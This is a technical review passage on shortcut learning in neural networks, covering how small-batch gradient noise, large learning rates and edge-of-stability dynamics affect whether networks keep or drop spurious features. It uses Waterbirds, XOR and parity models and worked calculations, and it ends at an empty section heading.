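# Effects of gradient noise, large learning rates and sharpness-aware minimization on shortcut retention

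## Shortcuts and what ordinary training does with them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training feeds it labelled examples and moves the weights, a little at a time, in the direction that lowers its error on those examples. Any pattern that predicts the label in the training data can lower this error, including one that no longer predicts it when the model is later used. Such a pattern is called a shortcut, or spurious feature. A core feature predicts the label both in training and in later use, and is usually harder to learn.

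Networks often learn the shortcut first and tend to keep it after learning the core feature. Some researchers think this depends partly on the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. They argue that noisy gradients from small batches of data, large learning rates, and a method named sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) each make a network learn its features more evenly and rely less on the easy one. Judging that claim requires some understanding of what training does without these methods, and a theorem now gives part of the answer for one small network.

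### Birds and backgrounds

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset that became a standard test case. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, and the network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. The bird is the core feature and the background is the shortcut. An example is bias-aligned if the background gives the right answer, as with a gull on the ocean, and bias-conflicting if it gives the wrong one, as with a gull in a bamboo forest. The share of bias-conflicting examples, written λ, is 0.05 here, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

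A network trained normally on these images eventually classified every training image correctly, including those 56. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average (weighting the groups as in the training data) and 60.0% on the group where it did worst. After one pass through the data, average accuracy was already 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what the background alone would give. The same problem occurs with text. In a task of deciding whether two sentences contradict each other, words like "never" served as the shortcut, and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%.

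*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) formally splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. Given the label, the core part has the same distribution in training and in use, and the spurious part does not. The paper concentrates on the case where the core feature predicts the training label perfectly and the shortcut only imperfectly. In that case, a network that ignored the shortcut would lose nothing, even on the training data. So if the network learns the shortcut anyway, the reason must be something about the order or speed of learning, rather than a lack of information about the core feature.

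Gradient training tends to learn the simplest sufficient feature first and neglect the others, which is usually called simplicity bias. Barsbey and colleagues concede that "simple" has no agreed definition, though in many test sets it is clear which feature is simpler. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on pairs of stacked pictures, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and an object such as a car or a truck below. When the digit always agreed with the label, the networks relied on the digit alone and got 0% accuracy on the worst group. When the digit agreed with the label in 99% or 95% of examples, they learned the lower picture as well, so even a small share of examples where the two disagree makes a large difference.

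One explanation for the neglect of other features is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). As *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes it, a feature that the network learns quickly reduces the error on every example it explains, which leaves too little gradient to learn anything else from those examples.

### The settings of the optimizer

Ordinary training means stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At step t the optimizer draws a random batch of b examples, computes the average gradient of the loss ℓ (the measure of error) with respect to the weights w, and takes a step against it:

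$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \nabla \ell_i(w_t)$$

Here b is the batch size and η is the learning rate, or step size. Gradient noise is the random difference between the gradient on a small batch and the gradient on the whole training set. It averages out as b grows.

Sharpness measures how fast the loss rises when the weights move slightly from where training leaves them. At a flat minimum, the loss rises slowly. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is designed to find flat minima by taking its gradient at a nearby point of higher loss, a distance ρ from the current weights.

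### Measuring reliance, and three outcomes

Two of the common measures are unbiased accuracy and worst-group accuracy. Unbiased accuracy is accuracy on data where the shortcut is uninformative, for instance with half of all birds on the wrong background. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut that the network classifies least accurately. Attribution methods assign each pixel of a single image a share of the network's output. Integrated Gradients, the method Barsbey and colleagues use, adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along a path from a blank image to the real one.

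All of these concern reliance, which is how much the output depends on the shortcut. Encoding is a separate property, which is whether the shortcut can still be read from the network's internal features. A balanced probe tests for encoding. It is a linear classifier trained on the internal features, using data in which the shortcut and core feature are uncorrelated, and it can be trained to predict either the bird or the background.

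A network can rely heavily on a shortcut even when it has encoded the intended feature well. On their own version of Waterbirds, with λ = 0.05, Kirichenko and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. A network that had seen no conflicting examples went from 38.4% to 94%. Both had learned to recognise the birds nearly as well as a network trained on balanced data (94.7%), but the background was overriding what they had learned. These networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, which may account for some of their skill with birds, but the stacked pictures gave similar results without pretraining. Blanking out the shortcut is an imperfect test, which is one reason to prefer the probe. With the digits, an empty top half looks more like a 1 than a 0, since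 a 1 has fewer white pixels, so the network may still be answering from the top half.

A report that an optimizer "reduces shortcut learning" could describe three different histories. The network may never have learned the shortcut strongly. It may have learned the shortcut and then come to rely on it less, while still encoding it internally. Or it may have learned the shortcut and then lost it from its internal features, so that a probe detects it no better than before training. Only the last two are unlearning, which means a fall in reliance on, or encoding of, a shortcut that the network had already learned. A single accuracy figure at the end of training is consistent with all three, so telling them apart requires measurements during training and probes for both the shortcut and the core feature.

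Retraining only the last layer on balanced data reduces reliance on the shortcut without erasing it. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out that this retraining changes how much each feature contributes to the output but leaves the shortcut as easy to decode as before. The same paper cites experiments in which networks came to rely more on whichever feature was easiest to decode before training. A probe may therefore find a shortcut that training never strengthened, so its score means little unless compared with the score on the untrained network. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) also treats encoding the shortcut and forgetting the core feature as separate processes. In the vision models it examines, earlier parts mostly help to encode the shortcut and later parts account for most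 of the forgetting, though neither process is confined to a single layer.

### A baseline that can be worked out

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, track the shortcut and the core feature throughout training in a network small enough to analyse. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ (exclusive-or, or XOR). Neither number alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label except in a share λ of examples, where it is the opposite. The remaining d − 3 numbers are noise. The network has two layers of weights and uses ReLU neurons, which output their weighted input when it is positive and zero otherwise. SGD trains both layers together, on fresh examples at every step.

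At first the output is close to zero and every example contributes equally to the gradient. Very early in training, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the neuron's output weight. The two then reinforce each other, and the shortcut weight grows exponentially. The weight on the XOR signal also grows exponentially at this stage, since nothing is suppressing it yet. The shortcut gets ahead because its weight also receives a steady additive term at each step. The corresponding term for the signal is smaller by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of inputs, so with 100 inputs it is about ten times smaller.

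Once the network gives confident right answers on the bias-aligned examples, those examples have almost no gradient left under the logistic loss. The shortcut then grows more slowly, and growth of the signal becomes exponentially small in the confidence that the shortcut has produced. This is much the same mechanism as gradient starvation, but the analysis here also gives rates.

The theorem covers vanishing λ, where the share of conflicting examples shrinks faster than 1/log d as the input length d grows. After on the order of log(d)/η steps, about as many as the network would need to learn XOR without a shortcut, accuracy tends to 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones. The theorem doesn't cover what happens if training continues. It also assumes a learning rate that shrinks as d grows and batches considerably larger than d, so gradient noise has almost no effect. These restrictions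 are useful for studying how optimizers affect shortcuts, because they describe training with small steps and little noise.

The outcome is different with constant λ, though the evidence for this is simulation plus an idealized calculation. LaBonte and Muthukumar trained ten neurons on inputs of length 100, with batches of 5,000 and η = 0.05. For large enough λ, the shortcut weights first rose geometrically and then fell, and around step 500 several neurons learned the signal. The neurons had split into separate groups, some carrying the signal and others the shortcut, and the signal group was larger when λ was larger. In companion runs with fifty neurons and large λ, the network eventually classified both aligned and conflicting examples perfectly, though it never fully lost the shortcut.

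### The arithmetic at λ = 0.1

The idealized calculation, their Lemma 5.1, treats one representative neuron. Let s be the size of its shortcut weight and g the size of its signal weight, and suppose that the output weight has size s as well. While g is tiny, the neuron's score for the correct label is s² on aligned examples and −s² on conflicting ones. Write ψ for the sigmoid function, ψ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and measure time as τ = ηt, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. As η goes to zero the updates turn into

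$$\frac{ds}{d\tau} = s\,\big[(1-\lambda)\,\psi(-s^2) - \lambda\,\psi(s^2)\big], \qquad \frac{dg}{d\tau} = s^2\,\big[(1-\lambda)\,\psi(-s^2) + \lambda\,\psi(s^2)\big]\,g$$

The two brackets contain the same terms and differ only in the sign between them. Aligned examples pull the shortcut weight up and conflicting examples pull it down, while both pull the signal weight up.

With λ = 0.1, the shortcut stops growing when ψ(s²) = 0.9, which gives s² = log 9 ≈ 2.20 and s ≈ 1.48. The aligned examples are nine times as numerous as the conflicting ones, but at that point each pulls one ninth as hard. The total pulls, 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9, cancel for the shortcut and add up to 0.18 for the signal, which therefore grows at a rate of 0.18 × 2.20 ≈ 0.395. A signal weight that starts at 0.01 must grow 148-fold to reach 1.48, which takes log(148)/0.395 ≈ 12.6 units of rescaled time, or about 250 steps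 at η = 0.05.

With λ = 0.01, the same sum comes to 59 units, or about 1,200 steps. The signal still reaches the same point, but much later, which helps show how vanishing λ and constant λ can have opposite outcomes even though the change between them is continuous.

The lemma counts steps from a point where the shortcut weight is already at its resting value. If that weight itself starts at 0.01, it grows at a rate of roughly 0.4 and needs about 250 more steps to reach the resting value, which would put the crossing near step 500. Signal neurons appear at about that step in the simulations, but the agreement may be luck. LaBonte and Muthukumar also use λ = 0.1 and inputs of length 100 for their picture of a suppressed signal, and the simulations involve ten interacting neurons while the calculation treats only one, so the calculation is better evidence for the mechanism than for the step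 count.

### Keeping the shortcut

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) shows that log 9 is the best possible score for any predictor that sees only the shortcut, not just for the one-neuron model, because a cue that is right nine times out of ten has odds of 9 to 1 and the right output is the logarithm of those odds. The paper also estimates that once a network has reached that score, the gradient towards the core feature is 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without a shortcut. At λ = 0.1 this is 36%, so the network learns the core feature at about a third of the speed.

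The experiments of Qiu and colleagues came before the theory of LaBonte and Muthukumar, who say it corroborates the findings. Qiu and colleagues mostly used parity functions, where the label depends on whether a fixed set of inputs contains an odd or even number of −1s. The core feature used ten inputs and the shortcut four. (Their λ is the share of agreeing examples, the reverse of the later paper's.) With 10% conflicting examples, the networks learned the core feature, but a balanced probe could still find the shortcut long afterwards. The last layer's weights on the shortcut also held steady, and a penalty on large weights made no difference. With 40% conflicting examples, the probe's score for the shortcut fell as the networks learned the core feature. So ordinary training can make a shortcut fade if the data contradict it often enough. The networks kept the two features in separate groups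 of neurons, as in the later simulations, and image datasets gave broadly similar results.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the core feature emerges more slowly, but the corroboration for retention and separate groups rests on simulation.

Qiu and colleagues use an idealized network to explain why a shortcut persists after the network has learned a better feature. The network's score is the sum of a core part and a shortcut part. For any finite confidence in the core feature, the loss is lowest with some positive weight on the shortcut, because the shortcut still makes most examples a little more certain. They write that this weight goes to zero as confidence in the core feature grows without limit, but solving their equation gives a different result. At λ = 0.1, the best shortcut score starts at log 9, about 2.2, and falls only towards half of that, about 1.1. By then the core part is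 large enough to decide every example, so accuracy is perfect in all groups and doesn't reveal that the shortcut still affects the output.

These results also assume an unlimited supply of new examples. In that setting, Qiu and colleagues found that networks fitted the core function perfectly even when only 1% of examples conflicted with the shortcut. Waterbirds, by contrast, is a fixed dataset. Sagawa and colleagues trained their network on the same images 300 times, and a network that sees the same 56 waterbirds on land backgrounds that often can memorise them. After that, training on them no longer reduces its reliance on the background.

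### What the learning rate changes in this baseline

In the idealized calculation, the learning rate η enters only through the definition τ = ηt. Halving η doubles the number of steps needed to reach a given τ, but the weights follow the same path, with the shortcut settling at 1.48 and the signal growing at 0.395. If two networks train for the same number of steps, the one with the larger learning rate is therefore further along that path and may look less dependent on the shortcut only because it has effectively trained for longer.

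Any effect beyond that must come from something the calculation leaves out. The calculation assumes infinitely small steps, so it leaves out steps large enough to overshoot or to move the weights out of a steep valley. It also follows the average gradient, so it contains no gradient noise.

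## Gradient noise from small batches

Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, write the SGD update as the full gradient plus an error:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left(\nabla L(w_t) + \frac{\xi_t}{\sqrt{b}}\right)$$

L is the loss averaged over the whole training set. The random vector ξ has mean zero and varies in each direction as much as the gradients of single examples do. Quadrupling the batch size halves the error.

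With learning rate η and batch size b, each step adds noise proportional to η/√b. Training for a rescaled time τ = ηt takes τ/η steps. The variances of independent errors add, so the accumulated variance is proportional to (τ/η) × (η²/b) = τη/b. For a fixed τ, doubling the learning rate therefore adds as much noise as halving the batch size. Smith and colleagues call the ratio η/b the temperature. The equivalence fails once η is large enough for steps to overshoot even with an exact gradient.

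Gradient noise comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples, so its size varies with direction. It is large where those gradients conflict and zero where they are identical. It also shrinks as the network fits every example more confidently, so the 56 waterbirds on land add very little noise once the network has memorised them.

### Rare examples arrive in bursts

If 2.5% of the training examples conflict with the shortcut, a batch of 16 contains none of them with probability 0.975^16, or about 67%. For a batch of 100, the probability is about 8%. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for the chance that a batch misses a rare feature.

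In LaBonte and Muthukumar's one-neuron model, when the shortcut weight stops growing, each aligned example pushes it up by 0.025 and each conflicting example pushes it down by 0.975, relative to the weight's size. A batch of 16 with k conflicting examples then gives a net push of 0.025 − k/16.

| Conflicting examples in a batch of 16 | Chance | Net push on the shortcut weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | +0.025 |
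| 1 | 27% | −0.038 |
| 2 | 5% | −0.100 |
| 3 or more | 0.7% | −0.163 or stronger |

So most batches strengthen the shortcut slightly, and a few weaken it a lot. These pushes average to zero, as they would at any batch size, so the rare large ones don't produce a net push against the shortcut. Any lasting effect of noise has to come from how the network responds to fluctuations. For instance, a large push might move the weights somewhere that many small ones would not.

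In this simplified model, noise acts mostly on a shortcut that the network has already learned. At the very start of training, the average push towards the shortcut is 0.475, while the noise at batch size 16 has a typical size of only 0.039, so it can hardly slow the shortcut's first growth. Once the weight has settled, the average push is zero and only the noise remains. The published simulations don't show what the noise then does to the shortcut, because LaBonte and Muthukumar used batches of 5,000 throughout, even with inputs of length 1,000.

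Small batches can also contain accidental shortcuts. An irrelevant yes-or-no feature matches a two-way label on every example in a batch of four with probability 1/16, and in a batch of 16 with probability 1/65,536. *Watch Out Your Album!* (2025) studies this in Qwen-VL, a model that handles images and text, by adding private content unrelated to the task to the training data and comparing the gradients with and without it. On one question-answering dataset, the similarity of the two gradients was 78.4 at batch size 1 and 84.6 at batch size 8, where 100 means identical, so the added content influenced updates from smaller batches more. Much of that influence may cancel over many updates, though a model can also memorise the content.

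### Noise against patterns that need precise fitting

The argument for noise as a remedy is that it constantly perturbs the weights, which keeps them from settling on any pattern that needs fine adjustment. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, prove a version of this for a two-layer ReLU network. Their data contain two patterns. One is noisy, spreads over many dimensions and takes many examples to learn well, but a straight boundary separates the classes. The other has only three forms, which lie very close together. The middle form belongs to one class and the outer two to the other, so no straight boundary works, but a network can memorise all three from a few examples. Some training examples contain one of the patterns and some contain both.

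With a small learning rate, the network memorises the precise pattern first. Because of gradient starvation, it then learns the simple pattern almost entirely from the examples where that pattern appears alone. If the rate starts large and drops later, the network learns the simple pattern first, from every example that has it, and learns the precise one after the drop. With N examples of dimension d, this schedule makes the test error smaller by a factor of roughly √(d/N).

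This proof relies on noise. To tell the three forms apart, the network needs neurons that switch on or off between nearly identical inputs, and noise keeps flipping those neurons. Noise doesn't disrupt the simple pattern in this way, because the same straight boundary remains a good solution whichever neurons are on. The large learning rate matters because it amplifies the noise, and Li, Wei and Ma show that a small rate gives the same guarantee if noise is added just before the neurons' on-off switch and later fades. The main proof uses Gaussian noise, equally strong in every weight and added to the full gradient. They treat this as a simplification of the noise from small batches, which instead has the structure described above.

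The experiment used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They placed a 7 × 7 pixel patch in the centre of many images. Each patch combined a random pattern shared by all classes with a slight variation specific to the class, so it predicted the label, but a network needed precise weights to detect the variation. In each pass through the data, about 20% of the images were plain photographs, 64% were photographs with a patch, and 16% were a patch on an otherwise empty image. Training lasted 60 passes. The large learning rate dropped after the 30th pass, as did the added noise in the run that used it.

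| Training | Accuracy on plain photographs | Accuracy on images mixed as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.1, then 0.004 | 87.61% | 95.35% |
| Learning rate 0.004 throughout | 69.89% | 92.83% |
| Learning rate 0.004, with added noise | 81.36% | 94.43% |

The small-rate network did about as badly as if it had barely learned from the photographs with patches. The same setup reached 65% when trained on only the 10,000 plain photographs and 83% when trained on the full set without patches. The large-rate network scored 87.61%, close to the 90% it reached when trained on the full set without patches.

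Adding noise closed 11.5 points of the 17.7-point gap between the small and large learning rates. Part of that improvement is probably a general benefit unrelated to the patch, since the same kind of noise raised small-rate accuracy by 4.7 points in a longer experiment on ordinary CIFAR-10.

The patch is an unusual shortcut because it is the harder of the two patterns to fit. On Waterbirds the background is the easier pattern, so by the same reasoning, noise would hinder learning of the bird. The networks that initially ignored the patch also memorised it once the learning rate or noise was reduced. Noise changed the order of learning, and therefore how many photographs the network learned from, but it did not permanently prevent the network from learning the patch. No test photograph carried another class's patch, so the tests don't show which pattern the network would have relied on if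 the two had conflicted.

### Noise that narrows what a network learns

Two lines of theory suggest that noise makes a network learn less evenly. *The Effect of SGD Batch Size on Autoencoder Learning* (Ghosh, Ha and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-neuron autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. It is trained on m datapoints of length one, all at right angles to each other. Many different weight vectors minimise the loss equally well, including each single datapoint and a range of mixtures of datapoints.

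With small starting weights and a learning rate of at most 0.2, full-batch training rescales the weights but keeps their initial mixture. With any batch smaller than the dataset, the neuron aligns with exactly one datapoint, with probability one. In the paper's two-point example, the weights start at (0.1, 0.08). Full-batch training takes them to about (0.78, 0.62), while SGD takes them to (1, 0) or (0, 1).

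Each step enlarges the neuron's components along the datapoints in the batch and shrinks the others, and these changes don't cancel out. Late in training, with batches of one, the logarithm of the leading datapoint's advantage grows by an expected amount of at least (log(1/(1 − η)) − η)/m per step, where m is the number of datapoints. This bound is small but always positive, about 0.012 for η = 0.2 and two datapoints.

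Randomness may not be necessary. Ghosh and colleagues also prove, for two datapoints and a restricted set of starting weights, that strictly alternating between the datapoints also leads to a single one. The effect there comes from each update using only part of the data. By one common measure, the small-batch solution in the ReLU version is sharper than the full-batch one, contrary to the usual expectation that small batches find flat minima.

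The theorem doesn't involve labels, so it can't be used to determine whether the surviving feature would be a shortcut. It also doesn't give the probability that each datapoint survives, though in the alternating case the one with the head start does. In a classifier, that would tend to be the shortcut. A network with many neurons could still keep both features, with different neurons settling on different ones, much as Qiu and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for the shortcut and core features.

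*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) describes a related process for SGD more generally. For common types of neuron, if all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, no example produces a gradient that would change them, so SGD can never make them nonzero again. Two neurons with identical weights likewise stay identical. Gradient noise can pull the weights towards these states even when the average gradient points away from them.

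For example, a weight that each step multiplies by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances, grows by 5% per step on average. But one step of each kind multiplies it by 0.9, so in a typical run it shrinks towards zero. In continuous time, a weight with average growth rate μ and proportional noise of strength ζ collapses to zero when μ < ζ²/2. In their general analysis, the corresponding noise term is proportional to η/b, so larger learning rates and smaller batches should both strengthen the pull.

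They then apply this to a two-layer linear network that learns several directions in the data, each with its own signal strength. Under their assumptions about the starting weights and the structure of the noise, the network never learns a direction whose strength is below ηζ²/2, where ζ is now the amplitude of the gradient noise. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, the network learns a shortcut of strength 0.9 but not a core feature of strength 0.4. If the learning rate later falls far enough, the core feature's weight can start to grow, but the closer the weight has come to zero, the longer this takes.

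In the setting Chen and colleagues study, ignoring weak directions improves accuracy on new data because those directions are mostly noise. The same mathematics applies when the weak direction is the core feature, so this mechanism could entrench shortcuts. But the theorem covers a linear network and data with no shortcut, and it doesn't measure how often entrenchment happens.

Chen and colleagues' experiments on ordinary image classifiers only partly support this account. VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 typically ended up with fewer independent neurons when the learning rate was larger, and also when some labels in each batch were replaced with wrong ones. Changing the batch size gave no clear trend, although batch size and learning rate are interchangeable in the formula. Chen and colleagues suspect that sampling without replacement and random image alterations complicate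 the relationship. Counting independent neurons also doesn't show which features disappeared.

*From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) studies Muon, an optimizer that gives the different directions of a weight matrix updates of about equal size, however large their gradients are. With full batches, this makes a network learn strong and weak features in parallel, but with small batches the network goes back to learning the strong features first.

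A one-dimensional version shows why. Suppose an optimizer uses only the sign of each gradient, and two features have gradients of 1 and 0.1. Without noise, both get an update of 1. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the weaker feature's sign is wrong almost half the time, and the average updates fall to 0.68 and 0.08. So small-batch noise restores simplicity bias for this optimizer. Smaller batches also gave lower-rank representations in vision and language models, meaning the internal features varied in fewer directions. Plain SGD's steps are already proportional to the gradient, so the mechanism in the sign example doesn't carry over to it directly.

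*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) also finds that randomly corrupting labels during training leads to sparser solutions. A sparse solution could rely on only the core feature or only the shortcut.

### What else changes with the batch size

Most of the evidence on gradient noise comes from comparing batch sizes, but changing the batch size rarely changes only the noise. With 50,000 training examples, one pass takes 200 updates at a batch size of 250 and 20 at 2,500. In the earlier calculation with λ = 0.1, the core feature emerged near step 500. A small-batch run would reach that step after two and a half passes, and a large-batch run would reach it after 25. If both stop after ten passes, the smaller batch looks far better at escaping the shortcut, even if noise has no effect.

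Giving both runs the same number of updates creates the reverse problem. The large-batch run then makes ten times as many passes through the data, which on a fixed dataset gives the model more chances to memorise the few conflicting examples.

Many researchers raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. This equalises progress per pass through the data, but it also keeps η/b constant, so small-batch and large-batch runs receive the same amount of noise over a given number of passes. Any remaining difference between them must come from something else, such as the oscillation that large steps produce even without noise.

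The stopping rule also matters, because stopping at a given training loss compares networks that fit the data equally well but may have trained for very different lengths of time. On synthetic tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that most of the effect of the learning rate disappeared when they compared runs at equal training loss. Batch size still changed how the updates were spread across the network's weights, which suggests that batch size affects more than training speed, though their tasks were not built around shortcuts.

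Smith and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 updates at every batch size, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Test accuracy rose from 93.5% at a batch size of 256 to 94.9% at 2,048, then fell to 92.5% at 16,384, even though 16,384 gave the lowest training loss of the three. They conclude that gradient noise helps a network generalise.

The tuned learning rates make that result harder to interpret. Between batch sizes of 2,048 and 16,384, the temperature η/b fell by half and accuracy fell by 2.4 points. But at a batch size of 8,192, the temperature was only an eighth of its value at 2,048 and accuracy was still 94.6%, so temperature alone doesn't explain the results. The test images also came from the same distribution as the training images. Shortcuts still work on such images, so higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean less reliance on shortcuts.

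### Varying noise alone

A cleaner experiment would keep the full-batch gradient, the learning rate and the number of updates fixed, add noise of different strengths, and measure reliance on a known shortcut. No such test from 2025 or 2026 on trained networks has turned up, though one may exist.

The most relevant study is *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026). It used a version of Colored-MNIST in which the network decides whether a handwritten digit is below 5, with the digit's colour as the shortcut. The networks learned colour quickly and the digit later. Smaller batches reduced reliance on colour, measured by comparing the network's answers on pairs of images that differ in only one of the two features. Adding random noise to the images increased that reliance. The batch-size result is direct evidence in favour of small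 batches, but batch size can affect training in ways other than gradient noise, and the network may still encode colour even when it relies on it less.

Their theory also favours small batches. It treats each training example as a player that reinforces one of two subnetworks, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature. In this model, full-batch training ends up favouring the shortcut subnetwork, while small-batch training ends up favouring the core one. But the model assumes that both subnetworks already exist early in training and don't interact, so it leaves out how one feature suppresses the other, which LaBonte and Muthukumar describe. Li, Gai and Zhang do vary noise separately in a simulation of their equations, but this tests the theory's consequences more than it tests real networks.

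Barsbey and colleagues also varied the batch size on data with shortcuts. The "spurious features" in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) are random patterns unrelated to the label. They can't act as shortcuts in the sense used here, so the paper doesn't test how label noise affects shortcut retention.

Flipping labels at random would be a poor substitute for gradient noise, because under the logistic loss it also changes the average gradient. If 2.5% of examples conflict with the shortcut and 10% of labels flip independently, the shortcut disagrees with the label in 0.025 × 0.9 + 0.975 × 0.1 = 12% of examples, and a perfect core feature disagrees in 10%. The best score for a predictor that sees only the shortcut drops from log 39, about 3.7, to about 2.0, so even examples that the shortcut gets right keep a sizeable gradient. A network trained this way might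 rely less on the shortcut because the flips changed how well it predicts the labels, rather than because of gradient noise.

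## How large learning rates could teach the harder feature

The earlier one-neuron calculation assumed infinitely small steps, so the learning rate only set how fast the network moved along a fixed path. Real steps are finite, and a large one can overshoot a minimum.

### When steps overshoot

Near the bottom of a valley with curvature a, the gradient at distance x from the lowest point is ax, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η takes x to (1 − ηa)x. If ηa is between 1 and 2, each step crosses the valley but lands closer to the bottom. If ηa is above 2, each step crosses the valley and lands further away. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a valley whose curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. At η = 0.09, each step multiplies the distance along the steep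 direction by −0.8, and the weights settle. At η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2 and the weights diverge, even though they still settle along the gentle direction. Steps are therefore stable only while η is below 2 divided by the sharpness, which is the curvature in the steepest direction.

Cohen and colleagues trained several networks with full batches and found that sharpness usually rises to about this limit, 2/η, and then hovers there. In this regime, which they named the edge of stability, the loss jumps up and down from step to step but still falls over longer periods. In a VGG image classifier trained with tiny steps, sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, a level at which any learning rate above about 0.0009 would be unstable. The learning rate therefore acts as a cap on sharpness. When the researchers cut the learning rate of a network already at the edge, its sharpness started rising again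 at once.

There are exceptions. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification (called logistic loss when there are two classes), sharpness tends to drop at the end of training. With small batches, it doesn't level off at any particular value, though larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. Cohen and colleagues don't claim that sharpness is connected to how well a network does on new data. The theory is also unfinished. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains the behaviour for one specially built function, and *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) attempts a more general account.

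A related effect, which *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) calls the catapult effect, occurs when the learning rate is above the limit from the start. An example is a network with two weights, whose output is their product and whose target is zero. When the output is near zero, the curvature is the sum of the squared weights. With η = 1, a starting curvature of 3 and a starting output of 0.1, the output alternates in sign and grows in magnitude, reaching 0.91 at the fourth step. These swings also shrink the weights, which lowers the curvature to 0.7 by the fifth step. The output then shrinks smoothly to zero. The *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) describe this as the curvature adjusting to the learning rate.

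The learning rate also has an upper limit here, which *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* puts at roughly 12 divided by the initial curvature for ReLU networks. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) also finds catapults under the logistic loss, depending on how cleanly the data separate into classes, but only for linear networks.

Overshooting could affect shortcuts if the steep direction is the one in which the network relies on the easy feature.

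### Why overshoots and undershoots don't cancel

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2023) analyze a case of this kind in *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*. Every example in their data contains a weak signal that indicates the correct class. Most also contain a strong signal, a longer vector that is also always correct. The rest of the input is random. They compare the strong signal to the background of an image and the weak signal to the shape of the object.

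Their network has m neurons for each of two classes. Each neuron outputs the square of its weighted input when that input is positive, and zero otherwise. Only the first layer is trained. The loss is half the squared difference between the output f and the label y, which is +1 or −1. The loss is therefore zero when yf = 1 and positive when yf is above or below 1.

The argument is easiest to follow with a single training example that contains both signals and nothing random. This also removes gradient noise, so any effect comes from the size of the steps. Let p be the typical size of the neurons' response to the strong signal and q their response to the weak one, so that yf is approximately p² + q². Write ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ for the lengths of the strong and weak signals. Each step gives

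$$p_{t+1} = p_t\,\big[1 + \kappa\,(1 - yf_t)\big], \qquad q_{t+1} = q_t\,\big[1 + r\kappa\,(1 - yf_t)\big]$$

with κ = 2η‖u‖²/m and r = ‖v‖²/‖u‖². The same error, 1 − yf, drives both responses, but the weak one moves more slowly by the factor r.

With small steps, yf rises towards 1 and learning stops. If the weak signal is a fifth as long as the strong one, r is 0.04. While p grows a hundredfold, q grows by a factor of only 100^0.04, or about 1.2. Fitting the strong signal therefore removes the error before the model can learn much from the weak one.

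With large steps, yf swings above and below 1. The weak response now depends on the sum of 1 − yf over many steps, and it would be natural to expect the overshoots and undershoots in that sum to cancel. They don't, because of what the strong response is doing meanwhile. Its change at each step is κp(1 − yf). Since p stays within bounds, these changes must add up to roughly zero over a long run:

$$\sum_t p_t\,(1 - yf_t) \approx 0$$

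Each error in this sum has the weight p. The network overshoots when p is large and undershoots when p is small, so it takes a bigger undershoot to balance a given overshoot. For example, an overshoot of 0.4 at p = 1.2 balances an undershoot of 0.6 at p = 0.8, since both products are 0.48. The strong response ends up where it began, but the errors themselves leave a remainder of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The weak response barely changes within a cycle, so it weights the two errors almost equally and receives a net push of about 0.2 every time. Over many cycles it grows exponentially. (The main text of the paper prints this sum with the opposite sign in two equations, apparently by mistake. The lemma in its appendix has 1 − yf.)

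### The theorems and the simulation

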